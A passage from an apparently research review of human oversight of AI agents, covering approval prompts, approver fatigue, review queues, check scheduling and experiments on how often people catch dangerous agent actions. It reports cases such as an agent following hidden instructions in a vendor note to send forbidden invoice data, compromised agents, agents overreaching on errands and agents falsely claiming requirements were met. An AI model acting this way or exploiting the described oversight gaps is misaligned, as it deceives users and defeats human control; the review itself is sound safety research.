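| Requests forwarded | Approver's average reliability | Danger caught if the filter includes it 90% of the time | Inclusion rate needed to match no filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100% | 90% | 56% |
| 50 | 87% | 78% | 64% |
| 75 | 67% | 61% | 82% |

These results are sensitive to the assumed slope. If reliability fell by half a point per request instead of two, the approver would catch the dangerous request 86% of the time with no filter. The 90% filter would then add only four points, and a filter that passed the dangerous request to the approver 80% of the time would lower the catch rate. If approvers did not tire, any filter that sometimes missed the dangerous request would lower the catch rate, though it would still save time.

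How well real filters work has to be tested. On Turan's hard cases, the risk scorer could catch every dangerous action only by also stopping nearly every safe one. An attacker can also design a request to look harmless to the filter, so the filter's inclusion rate may be much higher for ordinary mistakes than for attacks.

*READY or Not* (2026) proposes a way to decide whether a company's agent is reliable enough to deploy, and its results are similarly sensitive to the assumed success rate of human review. Lowering that rate from 90% to 80%, with the agent's performance unchanged, raised the average share of cases sent for review by 23 percentage points, to about 76%. At 80%, 311 of the 496 policies examined met their reliability target only by sending every case to a person.

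### Minimum review times and the queue

If a minimum review time keeps busy approvers from cutting reviews short, unreviewed requests accumulate instead. If 100 requests arrive each hour and each must take at least 60 seconds, they need at least 100 minutes of review per hour, or at least 1.67 approvers working without breaks. A single approver who spends the minimum time on each request reviews 60 an hour, so the backlog grows by 40 an hour. After eight hours, 320 requests are waiting, and a new one would wait more than five hours.

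Two approvers can keep up, but requests still wait when both are busy. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a design for building legal obligations into an agent's software, uses a standard formula from queueing theory for this wait:

average wait = *P*(all approvers busy) / (*n*μ − λ),

where λ is the number of requests per hour, *n* the number of approvers and μ the number each can handle per hour. With two approvers who take 60 seconds on average, both are busy 76% of the time and the average wait is about 2.3 minutes. Raising the average to 70 seconds lengthens the wait to about 20 minutes, because the approvers now have almost no spare time. A third approver would cut it to half a minute. The formula assumes that review times vary a lot. If every review took exactly the same time, the waits would be roughly half as long.

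Besanson compares the wait for approval with the action's reversibility window, the time within which someone can still undo it without mounting costs. In one example, purchase orders of €50,000 or more wait up to ten minutes for a manager's decision, after which the software refuses them. With a 20-minute queue, the software would refuse many orders that managers would have approved. Allowing the orders after ten minutes would be worse, since the control would stop working whenever the managers were busy. Besanson therefore argues that an organisation cannot set the threshold for asking separately from the number of staff who answer.

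A time rule therefore needs a limit on the number of requests. Reid and colleagues recommend a maximum load per reviewer for each level of risk. When requests exceed it, the system must slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers.

Each model's assumptions determine whether the extra seconds improve decisions. In Turan's curve, reliability depends on the number of requests, not the time spent on each, so a minimum time would have no effect. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, longer review always removes some risk, but only because the reviewer uses the time to check. Their model also includes a reason for slower review that the simple staffing calculation leaves out. Missed errors return to the same team as repair work, so an extra minute of checking reduces the team's total work if it prevents more than a minute of expected repairs.

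When several agents share one person, the order in which that person answers their questions also matters. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model agents that lack some information and can search for it, ask the person, or carry on with other work. They prove that no score calculated for each task separately can always put the questions in the best order. For example, it may be better to delay an urgent question if the agent will probably find the answer itself, so that the person can help agents that cannot. Their method estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other, and it cut costs by 18% to 31% on average compared with three common rules for asking.

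The model also shows that an agent with other work to do should often ask earlier, because it can do that work while it waits. Asking for approval earlier would widen the time margin. For example, an agent that requests permission for a database change while it still has tests to write gives the approver time to read the script. But Wang and colleagues assume that the person's answers are always correct, so their method reduces waiting and does not address misses.

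### Where to put checks in a long task

Some products have the user approve individual actions, while others let the agent work and have the user check the result afterward. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, looked for the spacing of checks that gets a task done correctly in the least time. They first watched eight people supervise agents. The participants typically checked whether the result looked right, traced any mistake to the step where it began, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while the agent redid the work.

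Their model turns this pattern into a formula. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step *i* and will next check after step *j*. The expected time to finish the task is

*T*[*i*, *j*] = confirm(*j*) + *P*(no error) × *V*(*j*) + Σ *P*(first error at *m*) × [diagnose(*i*+1 to *m*) + correct(*m*) + redo(*m* to *j*) + *V*(*m*−1)].

The sum runs over every step *m* from *i*+1 to *j*, and *V*(*k*) is the expected time from step *k* onwards if all later checks are in the best places. For three steps that each succeed 90% of the time, the chance of no error is 72.9%, and the chances that the first error falls on the first, second or third step are 10%, 9% and 8.1%. An algorithm works backwards from the end of the task, where there is always a check, and finds the best place for the next check from each point. It puts checks close together where the agent is unreliable, and further apart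 where confirming is slow or diagnosing and redoing are quick.

Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule on 48 people who supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did every kind of task once with the model's intermediate checks and once with a single check at the end. The intermediate checks cut the average time from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, or 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred them. They saved about 29% of the time when the agent made an early error and 2% when the error came in the middle, but made the task 4.5% slower when it came late. Each confirmation also took 38% less time, because people had fewer steps to review.

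This is good evidence that well-spaced checks save time when agents often fail, but weaker evidence about approvals of rare dangerous actions. Six of each participant's seven trials contained an error, so people had good reason to look for one. The formula also assumes that a person who checks a wrong result will see that it is wrong and find where the error began, but in the eight-person study, participants failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 trials.

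The larger limitation is that the model minimises completion time, and its checks come after the agent has acted. It accounts for the time spent redoing a step but not for irreversible harm. As agents improve, the schedule that saves the most time moves further from the one that would best prevent harm. In a simulation of a 16-step task with 99% accuracy per step, the model's best schedule had one check, at the end. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions account for money and risk, and require checks for high-stakes actions however accurate the agent is.

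Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, prove that if a person can make only a fixed number of checks, and each check takes longer as the work grows, the gaps between checks should never shrink as the task goes on. Early checks take less time and keep the agent from building on a misunderstanding. In a test on ten web pages, each built in ten steps, checks after steps 1, 3 and 6 led to an average quality score of 7.74 out of 10, while checks after steps 7, 8 and 9 led to 6.58 and required more reading. On 40 pieces of academic writing, an early schedule and the late one scored almost the same (5.06 and 5.05), so the early schedule mainly saved reading time. Language models acted as the human reviewer in both tests.

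Early checks are better for catching misunderstandings than for preventing harmful irreversible actions, which often come at the end of a task. An agent may draft and revise for an hour before it sends an email or makes a payment. A sensible design could put flexible checks early, where they save work, and keep a fixed approval step immediately before the irreversible action.

### When to take back control

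A supervisor can also take over the whole task for a while. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) model this choice by assuming that agents' errors cluster, because an agent that has misread its situation may build on the mistake. They use a Hawkes process, in which each incident temporarily raises the rate of further incidents. For illustration, suppose an agent normally has 0.1 incidents an hour, and each incident adds 0.5 to that rate, with the extra halving every hour. The rate is 0.6 just after an incident and 0.35 an hour later if there are no others.

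Some evidence suggests that incidents cluster. Models that used the history of incidents predicted later ones better than models that did not, both in records of coding agents and in a benchmark of multi-step tasks. The 78 coding sessions used for testing contained only 52 incidents, and Yan and colleagues call the analysis exploratory.

The rest of the model is simulated. A supervisor can leave the agent alone, or work with it and check its output, which costs more but makes errors less likely to spread. Each handover also has a cost. A learned policy that responded to recent incidents did better than leaving either the agent or the human in charge throughout. Its behaviour varied widely with the assumptions. When the agent started in control, the human's share of the time was 0.9% if incidents had half their baseline tendency to trigger others, 46.4% at the baseline and 73.6% at one and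 a half times the baseline. Raising the fixed cost of human work from 75% to 125% of its baseline cut the human's share from 76.0% to 13.7%.

In approval steps, *p* should therefore change with the agent's recent record. After a failed command or a false claim about its environment, a prompt may be justified for requests that would normally run without one. However, extra prompts use up the human's attention, and Yan and colleagues' model assumes a supervisor who does not tire.

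The policy is also unsuitable as an emergency stop because it sets how likely a handover is in the next moment, not exactly when it happens. Yan and colleagues say that critical incidents may need an immediate override. The policy also cannot help when the first incident is the disaster, and they call permissions and separate environments the first line of defence.

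## Experiments on whether people catch bad agent actions

The models above all depend on the share of dangerous actions that an approver catches, and most modellers assumed a figure. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 measured shares from under 15% to 100%. The experiments used different tasks and different definitions of a catch, which explains part of that range.

### One dangerous command in a coding session

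Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest experiment, and the one closest to an ordinary permission prompt. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

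The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Claude Code's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused only 6 that the reviewer allowed.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
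| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the tester or the reviewer could stop a command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. The reviewer alone stopped 89.0%, so adding the human raises detection by about half a percentage point. Testers caught 14.6% of the commands that the reviewer blocked but only 5.2% of those it missed (6 of 116). If their errors had been independent of the reviewer's, testers would have caught about 16 of the missed commands. The commands that the reviewer missed were apparently harder for people to catch too, which is the kind of overlap that Srivastava warns about.

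If each session had 50 prompts, people would also have to read more than 50,000 prompts to make the 6 extra catches, or nearly 9,000 per extra catch. This calculation assumes that approvers would behave the same way with a reviewer in place. They might read less carefully if they knew that software had already screened the requests, or more carefully if they saw only a few doubtful ones, but the experiment tested neither arrangement.

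Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. Turan assumed a similar decline, but Turan's approver starts out perfect, whereas these testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands from the beginning. A rule that cut the number of prompts might prevent the decline, but testers would still miss most dangerous commands. The decline may also be partly a selection effect, since people who click quickly are more likely to reach 50 prompts. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized the position of the dangerous prompt.

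It is hard to judge how far the 13.6% applies to real use. Sampling error is small, with a 95% interval of about 11.5% to 15.7% for 1,053 people. But testers lose nothing by approving a destructive command in someone else's test environment, and may reasonably assume that the environment is disposable. They might take more care with their own home directories. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful than usual, and regular users have had much longer to get used to the prompts.

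The comparison between the testers and the automated reviewer lacks a false-alarm rate for either. A reviewer that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is dangerous. A reviewer that catches 89% of the dangerous requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the safe ones would block about 11 safe requests for each dangerous one it caught. If it wrongly blocked only 0.1%, the ratio would be about one to one. Users might turn off the first reviewer but would find it hard to object to the second.

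Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it published in the article announcing the automated reviewer as the default. In a response with the same title, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that constant approval requests do not produce safe behaviour, but pointed out that the reviewer still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's related claims about resistance to attacks. According to his description of Anthropic's chart, the caption calls the participants "paid developers", whereas Anthropic's article calls them testers, so their programming experience is unclear.

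Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. This is compatible with its findings if such reviews are rare and deliberate. The experiment included no reviews of that kind, so it did not measure how often they catch bad actions.

### More information on the screen

The dangerous command in Anthropic's experiment was visible in the prompt, but other requests look harmless unless the approver knows what the agent did earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". The agent follows hidden instructions in a vendor's note and copies raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. It then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the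 approver cannot tell from the request that the file contains the forbidden data.

Hossain and colleagues designed an approval screen for such cases, the Cumulative Consent Ledger. It quotes the user's original restriction and describes the relevant earlier steps and the pending action in one statement. In the invoice case, the approver reads that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and that the agent is about to send it to the auditor. The screen does not label this a violation, so the approver has to compare the statement with the restriction, and can open the recorded events behind it.

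To compare four screens, the researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each screen. Every volunteer judged 12 requests, six of them dangerous. Workload is a score from the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire, and higher scores mean a more demanding task.

| What the approver saw | Dangerous requests approved | Safe requests refused | Median time per decision | Workload |
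|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 10 of 120 (8.3%) | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| The exact details of the action as well | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 12 of 120 (10.0%) | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| The user's restriction and a full log in time order as well | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 15 of 120 (12.5%) | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| The same facts, linked by a summary | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 17 of 120 (14.2%) | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

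Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The last step, from the log to the linked summary, tests whether organising the same facts helps. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimated the change in misses at −7.9 percentage points, with a 95% credible interval from −19.7 to +3.8. Under their model, the summary probably reduces misses but could slightly increase them. The interval is wide because each screen had only 20 users, and 12 decisions by one person provide less information than 12 decisions by different people. The researchers did not preregister the analysis and describe it as exploratory.

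Compared with the bare description, the linked summary doubled the decision time and raised the workload score by more than half. Approvers who saw it also raised seven more false alarms in 120 safe requests. The extra catches justify this when half the requests are dangerous, as they were here. If only 1 request in 1,000 were dangerous and all the rates stayed the same, approvers using the linked summary would catch about 0.3 more dangerous requests per 1,000, but they would also refuse about 58 more safe ones and spend nearly five more hours deciding. This is an argument for reserving the linked summary for actions with large possible losses.

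People with the linked summary decided about five seconds faster than people with the log and approved fewer dangerous requests, so slower decisions were not always more accurate. A minimum decision time based on how long the log users took would have slowed the more accurate group.

The summary did not help when the violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps. In the 30 decisions of this kind, each group approved 7 dangerous requests. The summaries in the experiment were correct by design. In real use, the software that writes them would sometimes miss a violation, and nobody has yet tested whether approvers notice a wrong summary.

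*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people use an agent's trace, the record of its steps and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The agent was Magentic-UI, which browses the web for its user. Most of the research team worked at Microsoft Research.

In the first study, people supervised the agent using its existing trace. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated one. Three of the six users noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. Participants found the trace long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final result.

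The second study tried three shorter displays. People recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text summary that linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. This ranking is tentative because the displays came with different tasks. People often said they had accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable. A sensible plan can still fail in execution, for instance when the agent visits the right website but misses a section further down the page.

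For the third study, the researchers built the list of requirements and assumptions into the full trace, with links to the evidence. Each participant judged four answers with this new display and four with the ordinary one, and half the answers were wrong. Accuracy was 77.1% with the new display and 72.9% with the ordinary one, or 37 and 35 correct judgements out of 48. Judging by the published averages, people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The two extra correct judgements came from accepting right answers that people had rejected with the ordinary display.

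The new display appeared to help people find errors faster. They took 230 seconds on average to correctly reject a wrong answer, down from 271, although the interval for this difference includes zero. Among people who accepted a wrong answer, average confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a real gain or loss in accuracy.

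The green tick beside each completed requirement is one likely source of false confidence. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wrote the annotations by hand from the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the display showed a tick. The Cumulative Consent Ledger uses a separate record of what the agent did and lets the approver judge it. Its users' confidence matched their accuracy slightly better than log readers' confidence did. The two experiments differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, but they suggest that an approval screen should not rely on the agent's own account to reassure the approver.

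### Time spent and defects found

A person can also have all the information and still fail to test the right thing. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied 36 people with at least basic Python skills as they worked with a coding agent. In each of six short tasks, the agent wrote one function. Participants could read, edit or run the code, or question the agent, before handing it over. The code was correct in two tasks and visibly broken in two. In the other two it had a silent defect, passing the supplied checks but violating one of the written requirements. Participants were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

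In a billing task, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Rerunning the supplied example would not expose the mistake, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

Participants found and fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Asking approvers whether they are sure would therefore have caught few of these mistakes. People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a little more useful, but mainly when compared with the same person's ratings on other tasks.

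Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. This difference doesn't support a minimum review time, for several reasons.

The first is that catching a defect adds time. The clock ran until the participant handed over the code, so the longer times include repairing the function and testing it again, which participants who missed the defect had no reason to do. Skill and motivation could also matter, because a careful programmer may both take longer and find more defects, and a mandatory wait does not make other programmers more careful.

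The results for individual tasks also don't show higher catch rates when people spent more time. The billing task had the highest catch rate, 75%, and the shortest average time, 6.1 minutes. The lowest rate, 8%, was in a task about overlapping class times, where people spent an average of 8.7 minutes. In that task, the agent's code wrongly merged two classes if one ended exactly when the next began. People who didn't think to try that case could spend a long time on the code without seeing a problem.

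Dissanayake and colleagues also traced how far each attempt got, which shows what a wait would have to change. The 43 failures break down as follows:

| Where the attempt failed | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| No checking beyond the supplied checks | 6 |
| Only general checking, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| A test of a plausible risk that was not the actual defect | 5 |
| A test that exposed the defect, which the participant did not recognise | 5 |
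| Defect recognised but not fixed | 4 |

A compulsory wait might have prompted some of the six who did not check to do so. In the other 37 failures, the participant did check. More time could have helped some of these participants think of a better test, but they would not have learned which test to run from a disabled button. Only an experiment that imposes the wait can show whether it helps.

Feedback looks more promising. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done. The share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. They did not check more often, but they targeted their checks better and interpreted the results better. Practice may account for some of the gain, since nobody went through a second round without feedback. Still, the result suggests that a seeded test could train approvers as well as measure them, provided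 they learn what they missed.

Any increase in alertness after a visibly broken result may fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after such a result, but only 1 of 11 when a correct result came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence about how long people stay alert. The overall catch rate was 39%, but rates for different defects ranged from 8% to 75%, so another six tasks could have produced a very different average.

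### Manipulative websites and everyday tasks

People who supervise an agent may look only where it is working. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested this with dark patterns, which are designs that steer users into choices against their interests, such as a consent box that is already ticked. They built 16 websites, each with one dark pattern. Twenty-two people did half the tasks themselves and supervised OpenAI's Operator agent on the other half by watching a recording of it at work. Letting the video run counted as approval, and skipping it as disagreement.

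Tang and colleagues write that supervision helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their results show that people avoided the manipulation more often when supervising the agent in only 10. In four tasks, everyone avoided it both alone and with the agent, and in two the rate was lower with the agent. Some gains were large. For example, 80% avoided the harmful default settings when supervising, compared with 33% when working alone. Each condition had about 11 people per task, so one person changes a rate by roughly nine percentage points.

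The gains do not show that supervisors did better than the agent would have done alone. In an earlier phase of the study, Operator avoided 11 of the 16 manipulations and stopped to ask the user in the other five. Those five tasks had the lowest avoidance rates under supervision: 82%, 80%, 50%, 33% and 25%. If the agent behaved the same way in the recordings, most of the harm occurred when it handed the decision to a person.

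Supervisors almost always examined an action when Operator explicitly asked for confirmation, and some stopped a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions. This caution could help them avoid a manipulation they hadn't recognised. But supervisors tended to look only at the product or browser tab the agent had chosen. They reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice, which distracted them from the website.

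The manipulations in the previous study came from websites, whereas *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested agents that overstepped on their own. 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervised 18 actions in a simulated day of errands such as email and purchases. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action individually, and a second had a model review them. A third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

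The rules work like decision thresholds that users set for themselves. They reduced the number of prompts from 18 to an average of 10.9, but the group with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer of the overreaching actions than the group that decided on each action individually (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). Based on Yan's counts, people with rules blocked about 40% of the overreaching actions, so those who decided individually blocked about 60%.

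The rules caused few of the misses. People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most decisions still went to a prompt. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, people had approved 133, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Fewer prompts therefore did not lead to better answers. Perhaps people who had written a rule felt that they had already dealt with that kind of action, but the experiment compared whole designs, so the cause is unclear. With only 18 actions, it was also unlikely to show any benefit that a threshold might bring after hundreds of prompts.

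### Why the catch rates differ

The main results vary more than sevenfold, and the experiments differ in how common the bad items were and what the researchers counted as a catch.

| Experiment | Bad items | What counted as a catch | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One prompt per session | Refusing the command | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 6 of 12 requests | Refusing the request | 45.0% with a bare description; 75.8% with a linked summary |
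| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | Half the answers | Calling the answer wrong | 54% with either display |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Silent defects in 2 of 6 tasks, visible ones in 2 more | Fixing the silent defect | 39% |
| Tang and colleagues | One manipulation per website | Avoiding it while supervising | 25% to 100%, depending on the type |
| Yan | 7 of 18 actions | Blocking the action, by refusal or by rule | About 60% with individual approval; about 40% with rules |

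A catch rate combines how well people can tell dangerous requests from safe ones with how ready they are to refuse. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separates the two. It measures the ability to tell them apart as

*d*′ = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate),

where *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve: 50% becomes 0, and 84% becomes about 1. A person who is only guessing has a *d*′ of 0. For the volunteers with a bare description in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the catch rate was 45% and the false-alarm rate 8.3%, so *d*′ = −0.13 + 1.38 ≈ 1.26. With the linked summary, it was about 1.77. These are rough values because they pool everyone's decisions, but they suggest that fuller information helped people tell the requests apart and did not merely make them refuse more.

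The same calculation for Anthropic's testers requires their false-alarm rate, which is missing. If they refused 1% of safe commands, their *d*′ would be −1.10 + 2.33 = 1.23, almost the same as for the volunteers with a bare description, who caught more than three times as large a share. With a refusal rate of 0.1% it would be 1.99, and with 5% it would be 0.55. The testers may have been bad at recognising dangerous commands, or they may have recognised them about as well as other people but been much less willing to refuse. Clearer prompts would help with the first problem, while the second calls for fewer needless prompts or for making refusals less disruptive to the person's work.

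People may be less ready to refuse when dangerous requests are rare. Someone who has seen 50 safe prompts has good reason to expect the next one to be safe, unlike someone who has already found two dangerous requests in five. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to be the dominant risk when violations are rare, and recommend experiments that vary how common violations are. None of the experiments described here varied this while keeping everything else the same. Yan's results fit this explanation poorly, because the group with rules approved more overreach even though overreach made up a larger share of the actions that could trigger a prompt in that group.

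Instructions and roles differed too. Hossain and colleagues asked their volunteers only to approve or deny requests, while Anthropic's testers had coding work to do, which the prompts interrupted. Mitchell and colleagues object to this double role. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) also studied people who were busy with a task, in a large experiment with agents that had been secretly turned against their users. Only a minority reported anything odd, even in groups that received reminders or interrupting alerts, and the researchers attribute this largely to people's absorption in the task. They asked participants about this afterwards, so their results measure what people noticed, not what they refused.

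The information on screen explains much of the difference between the four groups in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, because the screen was the main thing that changed. It doesn't explain the low rate in Anthropic's experiment well, because the tester could see the dangerous command, whereas recognizing most of the dangerous requests in the other experiment required knowledge of earlier steps.

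The evidence on whether expertise helps is mixed. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although the sample included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Li and colleagues found that technical specialists were no better than other users at noticing a compromised agent. They suggest that specialists concentrated on the quality of the output and did not question how the agent worked. Skilled programmers may therefore be good reviewers of an agent's code, but their skill is weak evidence that they will notice a dangerous command among routine prompts.

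## Experiments on pauses, forced reasoning, checklists and workload

The people in the experiments above could answer a prompt as quickly as they liked. Several teams have imposed waits, compulsory questions or time limits on some participants and not others to test whether such rules help people catch more errors. Most of these experiments involved AI advice, where a person answers a question, sees the AI's recommendation and decides whether to follow it. The results apply only partly to approval steps, because an approver decides whether an action may run, often without an answer of their own to compare it with.

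### Waiting for the AI's suggestion

Much of this work builds on *To Trust or to Think* by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), which applied cognitive forcing to AI-assisted decisions. A cognitive forcing function is a feature of a screen or procedure that interrupts an automatic answer and makes the person think. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where a doctor may have to name an alternative before settling on a diagnosis.

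In the experiment, 199 people chose ingredient substitutions to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal, helped by a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. One forcing design made them choose before they saw the AI's suggestion, another showed the suggestion only on request, and a third made them wait for it. People with these designs followed fewer wrong suggestions than people who immediately saw a suggestion with an explanation. However, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this over-reliance most.

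The main comparison pooled the forcing designs, so it is weak evidence that waiting alone helps. People also waited before seeing the suggestion, when they could look at the meal and work out their own answer. A minimum review time for an agent starts once the proposed command is on the screen, and by then the approver may have accepted it as reasonable.

### Ten seconds when trust is high

*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested a pause after the AI's advice. Participants answered each of 30 science questions twice, first alone and then after seeing a simulated AI's answer and its stated confidence. After each question, they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The AI was right 71% of the time. In one group of 30 people, whenever a participant's latest trust rating was above 8, the interface displayed a request to consider the advice carefully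 and blocked the final answer for ten seconds. A control group had no pauses.

When trust was high, participants given pauses relied on the AI more appropriately and made more accurate final decisions than the control group. The paper's headline figures, up to 38% less inappropriate reliance and up to 20% better accuracy, come from its experiments with explanations, not pauses.

Another group saw the message "AI is thinking" for ten seconds before the advice appeared, but only when their trust was below 5. This delay was meant to stop them from dismissing good advice, but it made little difference, so a ten-second delay did not always improve decisions. During the pause that did help, people had something to examine and were instructed to examine it, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of the extra time.

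Making the pause depend on trust was reasonable. In a related experiment, doctors who had disagreed with a wrong AI diagnosis switched to it 26% of the time when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. A selective pause also saves time. For someone who handles 500 approvals a day, a ten-second pause on every request takes 83 minutes, compared with 17 minutes if only a fifth of the requests trigger it.

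Srinivasan and Thomason tested explanations that supported the AI's answer and blocked the final decision for 15 seconds. Showing them only when trust was low improved decisions, but showing them every time made doctors' diagnoses less accurate than showing none. The study did not test a pause alone on every question, so the wait may not have caused the harm. Still, the result is a reason to test a universal delay before requiring it.

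A permission prompt could include the same pause, but it would be hard to tell when to trigger it. The participants reported their trust after every question, and when the researchers tried to estimate it from behaviour alone, their methods could not reliably identify moments of high or low trust. The participants also received feedback after each answer and saw a wrong recommendation in almost three of every ten questions, whereas an approver may see hundreds of safe requests and never learn that an action they approved did damage. Also, if the pauses changed how much people trusted the AI, the two groups' high-trust moments may not have been alike, which would weaken the comparison between them.

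### Required thinking compared with an equal wait

Waiting gives people time to think, but they may spend it doing something else. In *Who Thinks First?*, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) tested this with 398 people who wrote a short essay about the four-day working week. Afterwards, without AI, the participants judged eight AI-written passages based on the same sources as the essay. Four of the passages misreported the evidence or drew a conclusion it did not support.

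From the start, one group could use a chatbot that wrote text for them. A second group began with a chatbot that acted as a tutor, and could use the text-writing version only after their own draft contained a position and at least one supporting argument. The researchers call this design Engage-to-Unlock. Each person in a third group was matched with someone from the second group and got the text-writing version after the same amount of time, whatever they had written. A fourth group had no AI.

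| Outcome | Own argument required | Equal wait | Immediate access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 107 | 94 | 98 |
| Average time writing | 28.0 min | 27.6 min | 23.3 min |
| Average time judging eight passages | 17.4 min | 20.3 min | 22.2 min |
| Flawed passages detected and correctly classified | 44.2% | 44.7% | 38.3% |

People who had been required to develop an argument judged the passages 2.9 minutes faster (about 22 seconds per passage) than people who had waited equally long, but no more accurately. The differences in the last row of the table were not statistically significant. Across all four groups, people missed about half of the flawed passages.

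The most useful finding for minimum review times is how little many people had written when the wait ended. Of the 60 people in the equal-wait group who gained access before submitting their essays, 38 had not yet written both a position and a supporting argument, and 16 had written nothing. They were free to read or question the tutor, so those who had written nothing were not necessarily idle. But the timer could not detect whether people had done the work the delay was meant to encourage, and a disabled approve button has the same limitation.

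Su and colleagues recruited the equal-wait group separately, so the difference in speed may partly reflect different people. Of the 94, 34 never gained access before submitting: 12 finished early, 8 were matched with someone who never qualified, and 14 were affected by a timer fault. The result also concerns a later task on the same subject, not a decision about the text the AI had just produced.

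An approval step could likewise ask the user, before the agent starts, which files it should be able to change. The user could then compare a later request, such as one to delete the home directory, with that answer. Based on this experiment, the comparison might be quicker, but there is no evidence yet that the user would catch more of the dangerous requests.

### A checklist for an agent's plan

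Some agents show a plan before they begin work. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether compulsory questions help people find errors in such plans. Their experiment is the closest available test of a checklist for approving a plan. The 214 participants each reviewed five AI plans for writing tasks, together with the text the AI had produced from each plan. Three plans contained a deliberate error: one had a wrong step, one lacked an essential step and one included irrelevant steps.

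Participants first rated how ready the plan and text were for use. The control group of 60 then simply clicked to proceed, while the others had to answer questions:

- 45 people chose at least one step and identified an assumption behind it, either from a list or in their own words;
- 50 people picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed;
- 59 people did both exercises.

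They then rated readiness again and wrote feedback. The researchers checked the feedback to see whether participants had identified the error or correctly found none. The questions had no right answers, so anyone could complete them without finding the error.

| Measure | Differences that remained after correction for multiple comparisons |
|---|---|
| Changing the readiness rating | More common with the assumptions question than with no questions or the what-if question |
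| Overall accuracy of the feedback | Higher with the assumptions question than with the what-if question |
| Accepting a plan that contained an error | Less common with the assumptions question than with the what-if question |
| Rejecting a correct plan | None |
| Workload of the whole task | None |
| Mental demand of the questions | Lower for the assumptions question than for both exercises together |
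| Perceived helpfulness | Higher for both exercises together than for either alone |

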